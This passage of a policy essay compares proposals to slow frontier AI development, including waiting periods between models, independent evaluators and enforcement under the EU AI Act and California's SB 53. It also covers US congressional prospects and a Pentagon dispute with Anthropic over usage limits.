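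OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more definite about enforcement than the 2026 text, which offers a better measure but does not provide for an inspector. The 2023 text suggested that developers could agree to cap the yearly growth in AI ability, backed by a new organisation. OpenAI also expected an international authority to inspect the most powerful systems and restrict their use.

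Amodei published his proposals on the same day as Altman and Brockman. He wants the law to require risk assessments before training, independent tests and embedded evaluators. Under his proposals, a government agency could block the training or release of models too capable for their safeguards. He also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a significantly better model may help build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which exempts safety work.

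A fixed wait between models matters more as AI speeds up its own development. Suppose building a model takes 120 days, and every developer must wait 90 days before starting the next one. If AI cut the building time to 30 days, a developer could produce about twelve models a year without the wait, but only about three with it.

| Work needed for each model | Models a year, no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
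|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |

The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. Anthropic's own fourteen-day rule hardly slows the company for now, since it needs months to build each model. The limit is also voluntary, because Anthropic can shorten the wait or decide that a model does not advance the frontier.

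The four proposals differ most in what would happen to a company that ignored them.

| Proposal | Limit | Who would check | What would follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Safety standards, still to be agreed | Boards and outside auditors | No legal penalty |
| Pachocki | A ceiling on ability, not yet set | Not stated | Not stated |
| Altman and Brockman | Successive thresholds, not yet set | Not stated | Not stated |
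| Amodei | Safety conditions and a wait of 60 to 90 days | An agency or evaluators it licenses | The agency could block the model |

Embedded evaluators have had an early trial. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, assess its models and practices. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR published an estimate in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. An outsider could hardly have learned this without access. But thezvi complains that developers have not given evaluators the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. States subject to arms control inspections had a similar worry.

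### How the other companies have responded

The heads of the other developers have mostly supported restraint in general terms. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's first call to slow down in September. Google nevertheless released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

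Hassabis could have been sincere despite Google's releases, because in the two-company example, a company that wants everyone to pause still races when it expects its rival to. But the other companies can learn little from his support, since a company that intended to race regardless would also want its rivals to slow down.

Meta has been less receptive. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together, and cited Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips developers use, has less to gain from a slowdown. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, regards AI safety as an engineering problem that developers can be expected to solve. In testimony to Congress, he mostly said that he did not know or could not recall, according to reports cited in thezvi's *AI #197*.

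### Laws with penalties

A fine is coercion in the narrow sense if the company cannot escape it by ending its dealings with the government. An American developer cannot easily escape American law, but it could avoid future European fines by leaving the European market. The European Union's strongest threat is therefore close to a withdrawal of cooperation.

The EU's AI Act has the largest fines of the laws already in force. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its removal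 from the European market. However, the Act does not require anyone to pause, and it sets no limit on how fast a developer that meets its conditions may proceed.

California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, and Illinois has passed a comparable law. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic supported all three, but he now considers such disclosure rules insufficient and wants a regulator with powers like those of the agency that certifies aircraft.

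A $1 million penalty will not stop a company that raised $81 billion in a single share sale from racing, even if the company has to pay it several times. The penalty may still matter to a company that values its reputation, because a court would have established that the company broke its word.

Making a company's own promises enforceable also gives it good reason to limit the enforceable document to what it is sure of achieving, and to put its more ambitious promises in a separate document that carries no penalty. Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document, according to thezvi.

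Congress has considered stronger rules. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a bipartisan draft that would impose federal duties on frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue and override state laws on AI model development for three years. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar responded to Amodei's essay by saying that blog posts were nice but laws were better.

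A ban would remove the need to decide how much safety is enough, but somebody would still have to decide which systems count as superintelligent. It would also require the United States to give up an advantage that other countries might still pursue. Amodei rejects even a pause, because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely.

### A government that needs the companies

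A penalty deters only if the company expects to pay it. In the two-company example, the expected penalty for racing has to exceed 2 to make pausing the better choice whatever the rival does. If the company sees only a one in four chance that the government will detect a breach and punish it, the penalty itself has to exceed 8.

The current US administration is unlikely to impose binding limits on AI developers. Trump responded to Amodei's September essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. The White House's policy framework proposes no new regulators and would override state AI laws, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

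Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate in November 2026. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* argues that an AI bill could get the 60 votes it needs to pass the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat voted for the bill, it would need 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. That is possible, since four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But sponsors might have to weaken a bill a great deal to win that many votes.

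A government that relies on AI companies for its economy and armed forces may also hesitate to punish them, much as kings hesitated to offend their bankers. thezvi writes in *AI #196* that Trump intervened to have Huang reinstated at Nvidia after a sharp fall in the stock market. If so, investors' losses led the president to protect the head of a company he might otherwise have had to regulate.

The government has also used its power to try to loosen a developer's limits. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow every lawful use of its models. Anthropic accepted many military uses but refused fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. thezvi's *AI #156 Part 1* recounts that the Pentagon threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract and label the company a supply chain risk, a designation that could have cut it off from other business.

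Cancelling the contract would only have ended the government's own business with Anthropic, but the label would have been coercive because it would have interfered with Anthropic's dealings with others. Anthropic went to court, and *AI #162*, by thezvi, reports that a judge issued a preliminary injunction against the government on 26 March. The court protected a company's voluntary limit from the state, at least for a time. A developer with less money or a greater need for government contracts might have given in.

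The dispute supports another of Le Pogam's objections, that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down. An agency that can block models could favour a president's friends or punish a company that refused to help with surveillance. In his earlier essay, Amodei asked for safeguards against political favouritism and wanted the blocking power limited to four specific dangers. Such safeguards would depend on courts that the president cannot dismiss, as England's settlement after 1688 depended on courts that the king could not dismiss.

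Lawsuits by injured people can penalise a developer even if the president does not want it penalised, which is one reason it matters that Amodei would keep companies liable. But victims can sue only after the harm has happened, and they have to prove who caused it. A company also cannot pay for damage worth more than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to reduce the risk of a very large disaster.

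The president is least likely to block limits that also serve the government's own aims. 80,000 Hours suggests that Congress could require developers to protect their models from Chinese theft before they train more powerful ones, and could attach such measures to must-pass bills. This rule would bind developers, and members of Congress could support it out of rivalry with China even if they don't care about the pace of AI development.
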